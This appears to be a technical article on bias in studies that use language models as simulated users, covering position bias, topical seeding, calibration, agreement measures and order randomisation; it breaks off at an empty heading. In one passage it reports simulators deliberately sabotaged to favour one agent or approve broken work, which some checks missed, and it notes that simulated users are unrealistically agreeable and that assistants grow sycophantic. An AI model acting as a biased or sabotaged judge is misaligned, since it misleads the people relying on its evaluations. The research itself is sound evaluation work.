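# Reducing bias in simulated-user studies: order randomisation, topical seeding and simulator calibration

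## Simulated users and the errors they bring into a study

A simulated user is a language model instructed or trained to act as a person who converses with an AI system, judges it, or both. Developers test AI assistants on simulated users because real participants are slow and expensive to recruit, while a simulated study is cheap and can be repeated under identical conditions. *The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI* (2025) lists a second use, which is producing training conversations when real ones are scarce or private. But a language model playing a person does not behave quite like one. It tends to favour an option because of its position in a list, it raises different subjects than people do, and it is more agreeable. Any of these differences can change which assistant ranks highest.

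### A study with 500 simulated people

Suppose a team wants to know which of two assistants, A and B, people would prefer. The team writes 500 personas, each describing a person's demographics, values and preferences. One might describe a retired nurse of 58 who lives in Leeds, wants short answers and dislikes flattery. A language model acts as the simulator. It receives the persona with an instruction to talk about something that matters to the person, and it writes an opening message. Assistant A replies, the simulator writes the next message, and the exchange runs for perhaps five turns. The simulator then talks to B as the same persona. At the end it receives both transcripts and names the better assistant. If it picks A for 300 of the 500 personas, the team reports that 60% of users prefer A.

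The language model does two separate jobs in this procedure, and the first is to produce the user's messages. *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines this job as drawing the next message $u_t$ from a probability distribution $P(u_t \mid C_{t-1}, \Psi)$, where $C_{t-1}$ is the conversation so far and $\Psi$ is the information the simulator has about the person. $\Psi$ can be empty (for an average user), a list of attributes, or one individual's whole history of chats and documents.

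The second job is to judge. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) writes this as $R = J(C_1, \dots, C_n)$, where the judge $J$ takes one or more candidates and returns a result $R$, which may be a score, a ranking or a selection. A language model can do this job without having held a conversation, and often without a persona.

Some studies separate the simulator's two jobs, holding conversations and judging them. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 530 people and their simulated counterparts to compare the same four assistants. In one version the simulator only ranked transcripts that the real people had produced, and in the other it held its own conversations first. The separation is useful because mistakes in the conversations affect the judgements. Gohsen, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues (2025), in *User Simulation in Practice*, describe a competition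 in which debating systems argued against a simulated opponent that opened each debate in the style of a political speech. Most of the systems, themselves built on language models, replied in the same grandiose style, and the human assessors could not always follow the arguments. Few real users would have had such conversations, so comparing them would have been a poor test even with a faultless judge.

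The two jobs also have separate histories. In 1997 Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed testing telephone dialogue systems on a statistical user. Each of its actions depended only on the system's last action, so its replies often made no sense in the wider conversation. Engineers soon wanted simulated users for training too, because a system that learns by trial and error needs far more dialogues than any collection of recordings holds (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, *A survey of statistical user simulation techniques*, 2006). A popular design from 2007, described in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023), gave the simulated caller a goal and a stack of things still to say. By 2005 Schatzmann, Georgila and Young had already shown, in *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, that simple statistics were enough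 to tell simulated dialogues from real ones. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) called the gap between simulator and human the major limitation of training on simulated users, because a system tuned to one simulator may fail with people. Language models have been used as judges since 2023, when several groups proposed what the field now calls "LLM-as-a-judge".

### Noise and bias

Noise and bias can both make a result from simulated users wrong. Noise is chance variation. The model samples its words at random, so a second run of the same study might give A 291 picks, or 307. Bias is an error that stays in the same direction however often the team repeats the study. Much of the bias in simulated studies comes from artefacts, which are patterns that the simulation or its set-up produces and that are absent from real people's behaviour.

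Noise is the only error that shrinks as the sample grows. For a share $p$ measured on $n$ independent picks, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. If 300 of 500 simulated people pick an option, the share is 60%, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from 55.7% to 64.3%. With 50,000 simulated people and the same share, the interval runs from 59.6% to 60.4%.

Now suppose that only 40% of real people would choose A. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, use this same gap, a true average of 0.4 against a simulated one of 0.6, to show what goes wrong. The expected squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance:

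$$0.2^2 + \frac{0.24}{n}$$

At $n = 500$ the first term is 0.04 and the second is about 0.0005. Multiplying the number of personas by a hundred removes nearly all of the second term, which is only about 1% of the total, and makes the team more confident in the wrong winner.

Huang and Wu's group use this to measure how good a simulator is. They take survey questions that real people have already answered, build confidence intervals from simulated answers, and find the largest number of simulated answers they can use before the intervals miss the human average too often. By that measure GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was worth about 58 human respondents on American opinion questions. On school mathematics questions, none of the eight models they tested was worth more than about 20 pupils. These figures are for survey answers, not conversations, and newer models may well do better. A better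 model has a smaller bias, but a larger sample still cannot remove the bias that remains.

The harm a bias does depends on whether it affects both assistants equally. If simulated users overrate both by the same amount, the difference between their scores is still correct. If they overrate A by 8 points on a 100-point scale and B by 3, A's lead is 5 points too large. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) generalise this in *This human study did not involve human subjects*. When $Z$ marks the group and $\varepsilon$ is the simulator's error, the error in the estimated difference between groups is proportional to $\mathrm{Cov}(Z, \varepsilon)/\mathrm{Var}(Z)$. The comparison can therefore be wrong even when the average error is zero. High accuracy also offers little protection. They cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which labels that were correct 90% of the time produced an estimate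 with a bias of roughly 30%, and the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

*Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared how often AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user during a conversation, succeeded with simulated users and with people. On the hardest group of tasks, the agents never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On a moderately difficult group, they succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users and 39.0% with people. Such underestimates and overestimates partly cancel in an overall average, so a simulator can look accurate overall and still mislead about every kind of task.

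Artefacts can also affect the spread of the answers. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) describes a consistent finding that simulated samples vary too little and flatten or caricature groups. In the running example, the 500 personas might behave like a much smaller number of people, each repeated many times. Language models also tend to exaggerate effect sizes, and both tendencies make a study more likely to find differences that do not exist. In 156 published experiments that Hullman and colleagues review, language models produced statistically significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in human samples.

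As *The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI* argues, a simulation need not be perfect to be useful. A team choosing which two of twenty versions of an assistant to test with real people needs only a rough ranking, but a claim that 60% of users prefer version A requires much greater accuracy.

### Where artefacts enter, and the remedy for each

If the team always places A's transcript before B's, any position bias in the simulator, meaning a tendency to prefer an option because of where it appears, counts in A's favour. Kirk and colleagues found this tendency to be much stronger in simulated users than in people. The remedy is order randomisation, or choosing the order by chance for each judgement. Suppose real users are evenly split and the simulator picks whichever transcript comes first 60% of the time. If A always comes first, it wins 60% of the picks because of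 position alone. If a coin toss sets the order for each judgement, A comes first about half the time and its share settles near 50%. Each judgement is as distorted as before, but the distortion no longer consistently favours either assistant. Randomisation turns the bias into noise, which, unlike bias, can be reduced by adding more personas.

Shuffling transcripts does not help if the conversations never cover the subjects on which A and B differ. The simulated users in *PRISM-X* tended to discuss evergreen policy debates such as remote work and universal basic income. Only the real participants raised abortion, immigration to the UK, or events more recent than the simulator's training data. Kirk and colleagues attribute this to the training data and to safety training that makes models less likely to raise sensitive subjects. If A handles recent news badly, a study with 500 simulated users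 could miss this because hardly any of them ask about the news. Topical seeding addresses the problem by giving the simulated user a subject to start the conversation with, such as a recent news event.

*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "assistant bias" for the tendency of simulated users to cooperate and pursue the goal of the task, with little of the frustration or disengagement that real users show. The paper traces this bias to the training of the underlying model and notes that instructions to play a role fail to override it. A real nurse from Leeds might give up after a second long-winded answer, but a simulator playing her thanks the assistant and asks a sensible follow-up question, so the assistant's wordiness doesn't count against it. Simulator calibration addresses this bias by changing the simulator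 so that its behaviour, or the outcomes it produces, match those of a human reference group. The change can range from rewriting a prompt to training on thousands of human conversations.

The three points where errors enter a study affect one another. A simulated user's manner shapes how assistants reply, as the debating competition showed, and Kirk and colleagues likewise found assistants more sycophantic and more opinionated when they talked to simulated users. Randomising the order without correcting the manner makes the comparison fairer, but both sets of transcripts remain unnatural. None of the three remedies targets user drift, a further error in which the condition being tested implicitly changes who the simulated person is.

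The discussion section of *PRISM-X*, published in May 2026, recommends all three remedies in a single sentence to anyone who wants to simulate human preferences. Kirk and colleagues based this advice on the gaps they had observed, not on a comparison of simulations with and without each remedy. They randomised the order of the assistants throughout, which let them measure position bias but left them no fixed-order version for comparison. They did try giving simulated users the real participants' opening messages, which is related to topical seeding, and the results were much the same as without them. They did not test a calibrated simulator. Theirs was GPT-4o with a persona in its prompt, an approach they call relatively naive. The recommendations are reasonable inferences from a careful diagnosis, but evidence that the remedies work has to come from other studies.

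### Changing the simulator or correcting the result

Order randomisation, topical seeding and simulator calibration all act before the team has a result. A team can also leave the simulator as it is and correct the estimate afterwards, using a small number of real people. Suppose 100 real people, each matched to one of the 500 personas, go through the same study. Of these, 42 choose A, while their simulated counterparts chose A 61 times. The simulator has overstated A's share by 19 points in this group, so the team subtracts 19 from the original 60% and reports 41%. In the notation of Hullman and colleagues, the corrected estimate is a base estimate plus a measured adjustment:

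$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{corrected}} = \hat{\theta}_{\text{base}} + \hat{\Delta}$$

Hullman and colleagues call this procedure "statistical calibration", which is easy to confuse with simulator calibration. Simulator calibration changes how the simulated nurse talks and chooses, whereas the statistical procedure changes only the number that the team reports.

The correction removes the bias even when the simulator is poor, provided that the 100 people are a fair sample of the population that the personas represent and the sample is large enough for a stable estimate of the error. However, the corrected estimate has a margin of error that depends heavily on those 100 people. Changing the simulator does not guarantee that the bias is removed, because a model that matches human behaviour on last year's conversations may still err in some new way about an assistant released today. The two methods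 work well together, because simulated picks that are closer to the human ones can make the corrected estimate more precise.

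## Checking simulated users against real people

Before a team repairs its simulated users, it needs to measure how and how far they differ from real people, most directly by putting both through the same study. The result depends heavily on the measure. In one large comparison, a simulator ranked four assistants almost exactly as people did overall, but predicted individual people's favourites only a little better than chance.

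### 530 people and their simulated twins

That comparison, *PRISM-X*, grew out of PRISM, a dataset from 2023 for which 1,500 people wrote down how they wanted an AI to behave, talked to language models and rated the replies. Two years later 530 of them returned. They come from 52 countries by birth and lived in 32, though 42% come from Britain or the United States. Kirk and colleagues wanted to know whether people prefer an assistant that has adapted to them, so they compared four assistants, all built on Meta's Llama models:

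- the base model, as Meta released it
- a pooled model, with further training on the preferences of all PRISM participants together
- a personalised model, with similar training plus a set of learned numbers for each individual
- a prompted model, which received a written description of the person in its instructions.

Each person completed four trials on different topics: anything at all, their values, something controversial in their community, and their emotional wellbeing. In each trial, they typed one opening message, saw four replies side by side, and kept talking to all four assistants for at least two minutes. They then ranked the four conversations and rated each from 0 to 100. The assistants had neutral labels and random positions on screen. People liked the personalised model best, though its average rating was only 1.5 points above the pooled model's. The base model came third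 and the prompted model last.

GPT-4o then simulated each participant from a prompt containing their demographic details, their description of their own values, and their written wishes for how an AI should behave. In the easier task, it only ranked the person's transcripts, so both were judging the same text. In the other, it first held its own conversations with all four assistants, with the same instruction about the domain and for as many turns as the person had. After excluding trials with technical errors, Kirk and colleagues had 1,855 pairs of rankings from 497 people.

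### Measuring agreement between two rankings

Kendall's τ (tau) measures how similarly two rankings order the same items. It considers the items two at a time. Four assistants form six pairs, and for each pair the two rankings either put the same assistant ahead or they don't:

$$\tau = \frac{n_{\text{same}} - n_{\text{opposite}}}{6}$$

Suppose the retired nurse from Leeds ranks four assistants A, B, C, D, and her simulated counterpart ranks them B, A, C, D. The two rankings put A and B in a different order and the other five pairs in the same order, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and random rankings average 0. The share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, which here is 5/6, or 83%.

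The simulator in this example gets the nurse's first choice wrong. If it had swapped C and D instead, it would have got her first choice right, but τ would still be 0.67. Kirk and colleagues therefore also counted how often the simulator's first choice matched the real person's.

| Comparison with the person's ranking | Mean τ | Pairs in the same order | Same first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0 | 50% | 25% |
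| Simulator, after its own conversations | 0.11 | 55.5% | 32.3% |
| Simulator, reading the person's transcripts | 0.22 | 61% | 40.1% |
| The same person's ratings | 0.57 | 78.5% | 68.8% |

The bottom row shows human self-consistency, which is how well a person's judgements agree with their other judgements of the same material. Kirk and colleagues turned each person's four ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the person gave directly in the same trial. People contradicted themselves on about one pair in five. Self-consistency is a practical ceiling for a simulator, which can hardly agree with people much better than they agree with themselves.

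The ceiling of 0.57 is rough. People gave both judgements in one sitting, so they probably agreed with themselves more than they would have a month later. Both judgements were also about the same conversations. A real person who had four new conversations might well rank the assistants differently, so the gap between 0.11 and 0.57 isn't purely a failure of the simulator's judgement. Different conversations can't explain the gap when the simulator reads the person's own transcripts, and even then its τ was less than half the human figure.

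The odds that Kirk and colleagues report imply that people ranked the personalised model first in about a third of trials. A rule that always picked that model, regardless of the person, would therefore match about a third of first choices, though using it requires knowing in advance which assistant is most popular. The simulator did no better than this rule after holding its own conversations, but beat it by about seven percentage points when given the person's transcripts.

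### Why group results can be right when individual ones are wrong

At the group level, GPT-4o's rankings closely matched people's. Kirk and colleagues summarised the rankings with a Plackett–Luce model, which gives each of the four assistants a "worth". An assistant's chance of ranking first is its worth divided by the sum of all four, and second place is then chosen from the remaining three in the same way. The simulated worths correlated with the human ones at 0.99 when GPT-4o read people's transcripts and at 0.98 when it held its own conversations.

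A simulator can predict individuals poorly and still get the overall share right, because errors about individuals can cancel in the total. Suppose 60% of real people prefer assistant A to assistant B. A simulator that picks A for a random 60% of the personas reports exactly the right share, but it matches individual people only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A simulator that picks A for everybody matches more people, 60%, but overstates A's share as 100%.

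In surveys, too, a model can predict the average answer to a question fairly well but predict poorly how individuals differ from it. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) splits each person's answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from the average. In one collection of 18 studies, GPT-4.1's average predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with the average human answers across 133 questions, but its predictions of each person's deviation accounted for only 4.4% of the variation. Across four datasets, that figure ranged from 1.8% to 10.8%. In all four, using the average human answer for everyone would have predicted individuals more accurately than the simulated answers did.

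The persona did have some effect. The 4.4% fell almost to zero when Ahn and colleagues assigned each participant's predictions to someone else. In a dataset where participants answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, 61% of the variation in their deviations was stable. Most of what the language model missed was therefore lasting differences between people, not random answering.

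A simulator that reproduces the overall effect of an experiment may not predict how individuals respond, and one that predicts individuals better may still get the overall effect wrong. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) compares people with "digital twins", simulated respondents that each stand for one real person, across several experiments. In an experiment on framing, the standardised effect was 0.76 for people and 0.94 for their twins, but the correlation between individuals and their own twins was only 0.003. In another experiment, that correlation was 0.26, the highest of the set, but the twins' overall effect was in the wrong direction.

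### Four assistants are too few

The correlations of 0.99 and 0.98 are each based on only four assistants. If these are a sample of all the assistants a team might want to compare, the usual 95% interval around 0.98 runs from 0.33 to 1.00. A correlation can also stay high when two nearly tied assistants swap places. When GPT-4o read people's transcripts, it ranked the pooled model above the personalised one, whereas people ranked them the other way round, and the correlation was still 0.99. That order matters because one of the study's main questions was whether personalisation adds anything to pooled training.

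The human ranking may also have been unusually easy to reproduce. The pooled and personalised models wrote the longest replies, and the prompted model wrote the shortest. Kirk and colleagues found that people and simulated users favoured long replies to about the same degree. A simulator that matched people only in preferring long replies would have put these four assistants in roughly the right order, but it would not help rank assistants whose replies were equally long.

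*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test. It uses 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine assistants on mathematics problems or on writing a document. Dividing each assistant's results by problem difficulty or document type gave 27 data points per task instead of four. The best simulators reached a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.77 for mathematics and 0.70 for writing.

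These figures are lower than 0.98 but are better evidence of a real relationship. The same calculation gives an interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.89 for the mathematics result, and the true uncertainty is somewhat larger because the 27 points come from nine assistants and are not fully independent. The simulators also had help that would not be available in an ordinary study, because Dou and colleagues based each user profile on the conversation that the simulator was supposed to imitate.

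### Customer service with 451 people

Many studies use simulated users to test whether an agent can finish a task. Checking these simulators against real people means comparing how often the agent succeeds with each. τ-bench (unrelated to Kendall's τ) is a widely used test of this kind. The customer, normally played by a language model, has written instructions, such as to return an air purifier or change a flight. The agent can look up and change the company's records, and a program checks whether the records end up correct.

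Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people in the United States play the customer. Together, these participants attempted each of the 165 tasks three times, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8% of tasks.

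In one published example, a person who wanted to return an air purifier typed just a name and postcode, ran into an identification error, and could not say which order it was. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave its details in full sentences, confirmed the order number and finished in three. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" because the simulated customer volunteers information and goes along with the agent, so the agent does not have to cope with vagueness or impatience.

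To compare 31 simulators, they built the User-Sim Index, a score from 0 to 100 that averages six parts. Four parts describe behaviour. For each behaviour, such as the share of messages with a polite phrase, the score depends on the simulator's value $M$ and the human value $H$:

$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}$$

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 48. The fifth part compares the agent's success rates. The sixth compares a language model's and a person's answers to a survey about the same conversation, and the score falls as their answers diverge. The table shows the results for the best simulator and for one with very uneven scores. The human column compares three separate groups of participants with one another.

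| Part of the index | What it compares | Human groups | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness and variety of messages | 87.4 | 45.1 | 26.4 |
| Information pattern | How much detail the user gives, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | Doubt, certainty and questions | 88.0 | 74.5 | 50.8 |
| Error reaction | Emotion, accusations and changes of plan | 93.5 | 87.6 | 48.9 |
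| Outcome calibration | The agent's success, by task difficulty | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Evaluation | Survey answers about the conversation | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.7 |
| **User-Sim Index** | Average of the six | **92.7** | **76.0** | **60.3** |

The best simulator scored 76.0, compared with 92.7 for people, and was weakest in writing style. More capable models did not reliably score higher. For example, Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, while the much older Claude 3 Haiku scored 61.8. None of the four specially trained simulators in the comparison matched the human score either.

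The index's component scores are more useful than their average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote very unlike a customer, but the agent's success rates with it were as close to those with real people as one human group's were to another's. GPT-3.5-turbo scored higher on the index, at 62.1, even though the agent's success rates with it were by far the furthest from the human ones among all 31 simulators. A team interested only in whether agents succeed would therefore choose the wrong one of these two simulators if it relied on the index.

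Another weakness of the behavioural parts is that they compare averages over all messages. The error-reaction part, for example, counts words of frustration anywhere in the conversation, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake. A simulator that expressed frustration as often as people do but at the wrong moments would score well. The people were also playing a role, and someone who has really lost a luggage set may be less patient than a paid participant with an instruction sheet.

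### Outcome calibration error

The fifth part of the index deserves its own definition, because later studies use it to judge whether a remedy has worked. Outcome calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between an agent's success rate with simulated users and with humans, taken over groups of tasks of similar difficulty. The abbreviation comes from "expected calibration error", an older measure of whether a classifier is right as often as its stated confidence implies, which *Lost in Simulation* adapted to simulated users. If group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ tasks, then

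$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|p_b^{\text{sim}} - p_b^{\text{human}}\right|$$

where $p_b$ is the agent's success rate in that group. Suppose there are 100 tasks:

| Difficulty | Tasks | Success with simulated users | Success with people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Moderate | 30 | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Hard | 30 | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| All | 100 | 60% | 60% | 0 |

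The overall success rates are identical, but the ECE is 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.12, so the simulated success rate is off by an average of 12 percentage points per task. The formula uses the absolute size of each gap, so overestimates and underestimates don't cancel as they do in the overall average.

Even a perfect simulator would not have an ECE of zero, because chance differences count as error and never cancel out. When Zhou and colleagues compared their human groups with one another, the ECE was 0.081, which is the sensible target for a study of that size. Most of their simulators scored between 0.08 and 0.19. Newer models do not necessarily score lower. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports 0.188 for GPT-5.5 and 0.069 for a simulator trained for the purpose.

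A simulator's expected calibration error (ECE) also depends on which people it is compared with, so a simulator that passes a check against one group may fail against another. *Lost in Simulation* reports an ECE (multiplied by 100) of 15.1 for American participants as a whole, 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

The way a study sorts its tasks can also affect the measured gap between simulated and real users. *Lost in Simulation* sorted tasks by how often the agent succeeded with a simulated user in five runs, then compared those same rates with the results from real users. An agent that can do a task one time in five will fail all five runs about a third of the time. Some tasks in the "0%" group were therefore probably easier than they looked, and part of the gap on the hardest tasks comes from the sorting. Zhou and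 colleagues reduced this problem by sorting tasks by the average success rate across all their simulators.

Finally, "success" here is decided by a program that checks the records. People who had taken part in the conversations often disagreed with it. They considered 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successes, and a third of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partial successes. A low ECE is therefore good evidence that a simulator preserves the benchmark's difficulty, but not that real customers would be satisfied.

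### Which measure for which purpose

A team that wants to pick the best of several assistants should check whether simulated and real users rank them in the same order. The check needs many assistants, including some that are similar in quality, because almost any simulator can separate a strong assistant from a very weak one. To support a claim such as "60% of users prefer A", the team has to compare the simulated and real percentages directly, because a correlation stays the same if the simulator exaggerates every difference by the same factor.

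Claims about individuals or personalisation should be checked with Kendall's τ or the share of matching first choices, compared with how consistently people repeat their own answers. Agreement at the individual level also determines how much simulated answers can add to a small human sample. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, when the correlation between people and their digital twins is below 0.10, simulated answers can reduce the variance of the human estimate by less than 1%, however many there are.

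ECE is the natural measure for an agent's success rate. Behavioural scores are most useful for showing what to fix in a simulator, but they are a poor substitute for checking outcomes. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) found that different measures of how human a simulator seems ranked simulators differently, and that none consistently identified the one with the most accurate outcomes.

Most measures fail to detect some simulator faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) sabotaged a simulator in ten ways, for example by telling it to favour one agent, approve broken work or pursue a different goal, and checked whether its scores fell. On three earlier sets of measures, the scores fell reliably for only five or six of the ten faults. None of the three sets revealed the favouritism, although it changed the agents' ranks. Sabotage could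 even make the simulator's average behaviour look more human, because the intact simulator talked for longer than real users do and one fault cut its conversations short.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose combining three checks: whether the simulation ranks the agents in the right order, whether simulated users behave like people on average, and whether each simulated user keeps to the goals, requirements and manner of the person it represents. Together the checks revealed all ten faults, though the same team designed both the faults and the checks. When they applied the checks to six simulators and 351 real sessions, no simulator came first on all three.

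Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks, which should cover every domain and include both easy and hard ones. Researchers can then report whether the ranking of the agents and the study's main conclusions stay the same.

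## Randomising the order in which options are shown

Kirk and colleagues shuffled the four assistants in every *PRISM-X* trial, so the assistant in each position should have been ranked first about 25% of the time. People's rankings came close to that, but GPT-4o strongly preferred whichever assistant was shown first, especially when it judged conversations it had held itself.

| Position of the assistant | First places from people | From GPT-4o, reading people's transcripts | From GPT-4o, after its own conversations |
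|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24.1% | 33.8% | 44.9% |
| Second | 23.2% | about 28% | about 24% |
| Third | 24.1% | about 23% | about 23% |
| Fourth | 28.6% | 15.0% | 7.2% |

The rounded figures follow from the odds ratios in the paper. People's slight preference for the fourth position fits the way readers of left-to-right languages look at a screen. GPT-4o receives all four transcripts in sequence as one long text, and Kirk and colleagues attribute its preference to this.

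The prompt told GPT-4o that its ranking "should not be biased by the order of the AI assistants". Kirk and colleagues did not test the prompt without this sentence, so the instruction may have helped a little, but it did not eliminate the bias.

If a team always listed four equally good assistants in the same order, a bias like the one in the last column would give the first-listed assistant 44.9% of the first-place rankings. With 500 simulated people, the 95% interval around that share is 40.5% to 49.3%, so the team would wrongly report that the first-listed assistant was clearly the best.

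A fixed order can also reverse a real difference. People in *PRISM-X* ranked the personalised model first in about 33% of trials and the prompted model first in about 16%. Suppose a simulator shares people's opinion of the four models but has GPT-4o's position bias, and the team always lists the prompted model first and the personalised model last. If the odds for quality and position multiply, as in the kind of statistical model Kirk and colleagues fitted, the simulator would rank the prompted model first in about 33% of trials and the personalised model first in about 11%.

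### A new order for every judgement

Order randomisation takes five steps:

1. Give each assistant an internal code that the simulator never sees.
2. Before each judgement, draw one of the possible orders at random. Four assistants have 24.
3. Place the transcripts in the prompt in that order and label them by place, so that "Assistant A" always means the first transcript.
4. Translate the simulator's answer from labels back to internal codes.
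5. Save the order together with the answer.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong. If two transcripts are swapped, an answer of "A" is a vote for the other assistant. A team that forgets to translate answers back to the original labels will count votes by position instead of by assistant, and mistake the simulator's position bias for a preference between the assistants.

The order also has to be randomised separately for each judgement. A single coin toss for the whole study only decides which assistant gets the advantage. A program that accidentally resets its random-number generator to the same seed before every call has the same problem, because it draws the same order every time.

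Random ordering still leaves some assistants in first position slightly more often than others. With 500 personas and four assistants, each assistant comes first 125 times on average, but the count usually falls anywhere from 106 to 144. Even with a position bias as strong as GPT-4o's, this unevenness contributes only about 0.6 percentage points to a standard error of 1.9. With 40 personas, it contributes about 2 points to a standard error of nearly 7.

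A team can also have each case judged several times. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) compared five language models on 3,000 questions. GPT-5.2 ranked the five answers to each question five times, with the answers in a new random order on every call, for a total of 15,000 rankings. This took five times as many calls as a single round, but the repeats showed how much order and chance together changed the rankings. The average Kendall's τ between rankings of the same question was 0.776.

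### Both orders for every pair

With only two options, a team can show both possible orders and compare the answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) made this swap test a standard check on model judges. GPT-3.5 answered each opening question in the paper's benchmark twice, producing pairs of very similar answers. Three models then judged each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46.2% and Claude-v1 for 23.8%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first.

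The test was deliberately hard, with answers that even people could not always tell apart. Adding three examples of good judgements to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5% but made each call four times as expensive. A judge that declared every pair a tie would always pass the swap test, and Zheng and colleagues point out that a more consistent judge is not necessarily more accurate.

Two ways to deal with order bias have been proposed. The cautious one is to call the judge twice, swapping the answers' order, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Any other result is a tie. The second is to assign positions at random, which works when there are many comparisons. A team that wants to report a share, such as "60% prefer A", can also run both orders and give each assistant half a vote when the verdicts conflict.

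Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, show mathematically why a single order is not enough. Let $\ell_{AB}$ be the log-odds that the judge picks A over B when A comes first, and $\ell_{BA}$ the log-odds that it picks A when B comes first. If coming first always adds the same amount to an option's log-odds, then

$$\theta = \frac{\ell_{AB} + \ell_{BA}}{4}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\ell_{AB} - \ell_{BA}}{4}$$

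where $\theta$ is the judge's preference for A itself and $\beta$ is the advantage of coming first. Suppose a judge picks A 80% of the time when A comes first and 40% of the time when A comes second. The log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41, so $\theta$ is about 0.25 and $\beta$ about 0.45. Without the position bias, the judge would pick A about 62% of the time. The 80% alone could equally have come from a judge that strongly prefers A or from one that strongly prefers the first position.

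A judge normally returns a choice rather than a probability, so estimating $\beta$ takes many pairs. Randomising the order across many personas also provides evidence from both orders, because A comes first for some personas and second for others. But only judging the same pair in both orders can show whether a particular verdict depended on the order.

A judge can be inconsistent without having position bias. One that tossed a coin would contradict itself on half the pairs without favouring either position. The team should therefore count how many of the inconsistent verdicts favoured the option shown first and how many favoured the one shown second. A large difference between the counts indicates position bias, whereas similar counts suggest that the inconsistency is mostly random.

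### Balanced orders for four options

Four options have too many orders for a simple swap, but four well-chosen orders are enough to put every option in every position once. Such an arrangement is a Latin square. Here it is for assistants W, X, Y and Z:

| Order | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W | X | Z | Y |
| 2 | X | Y | W | Z |
| 3 | Y | Z | X | W |
| 4 | Z | W | Y | X |

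In this square, each assistant also comes immediately after each of the others exactly once. In the more obvious square (WXYZ, XYZW, YZWX, ZWXY), X comes immediately after W in three of the four orders, so if W is very poor, X may look better by contrast.

A team can split the four orders evenly among the 500 personas, so that 125 see each one, or have every persona judge all four. Using all 24 possible orders also balances any effect of the sequence as a whole, but the number of possible orders rises to 120 for five options and 720 for six. The table compares what these designs require for 500 personas and four assistants.

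| Procedure | Calls to the simulator | Transcripts it reads | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random order per persona | 500 | 2,000 | Each assistant is in each position about 125 times |
| One Latin-square order per persona | 500 | 2,000 | Exactly 125 times |
| All four Latin-square orders per persona | 2,000 | 8,000 | Equal for every persona |
| All six pairs in both orders, per persona | 6,000 | 12,000 | Equal for every persona and every pair |
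| All 24 orders per persona | 12,000 | 48,000 | Equal for every persona and every sequence |

Dividing the orders in a Latin square evenly among the personas takes no more work than drawing orders at random, and it is slightly more precise. With equally good assistants and GPT-4o's bias from *PRISM-X*, it lowers the variance of each assistant's share by about 9%, roughly as much as adding 10% more personas would. The team should still assign the orders to personas at random. Persona files are often sorted, by country for example, so assigning orders in a regular cycle could pair one order with a particular kind of person.

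One Latin-square order per persona is a sensible default for estimating an overall share. Using all four orders for each persona is easier to justify in a study of personalisation, because the results depend on each person's own ranking, and balancing orders across personas does not correct individual judgements.

### Labels

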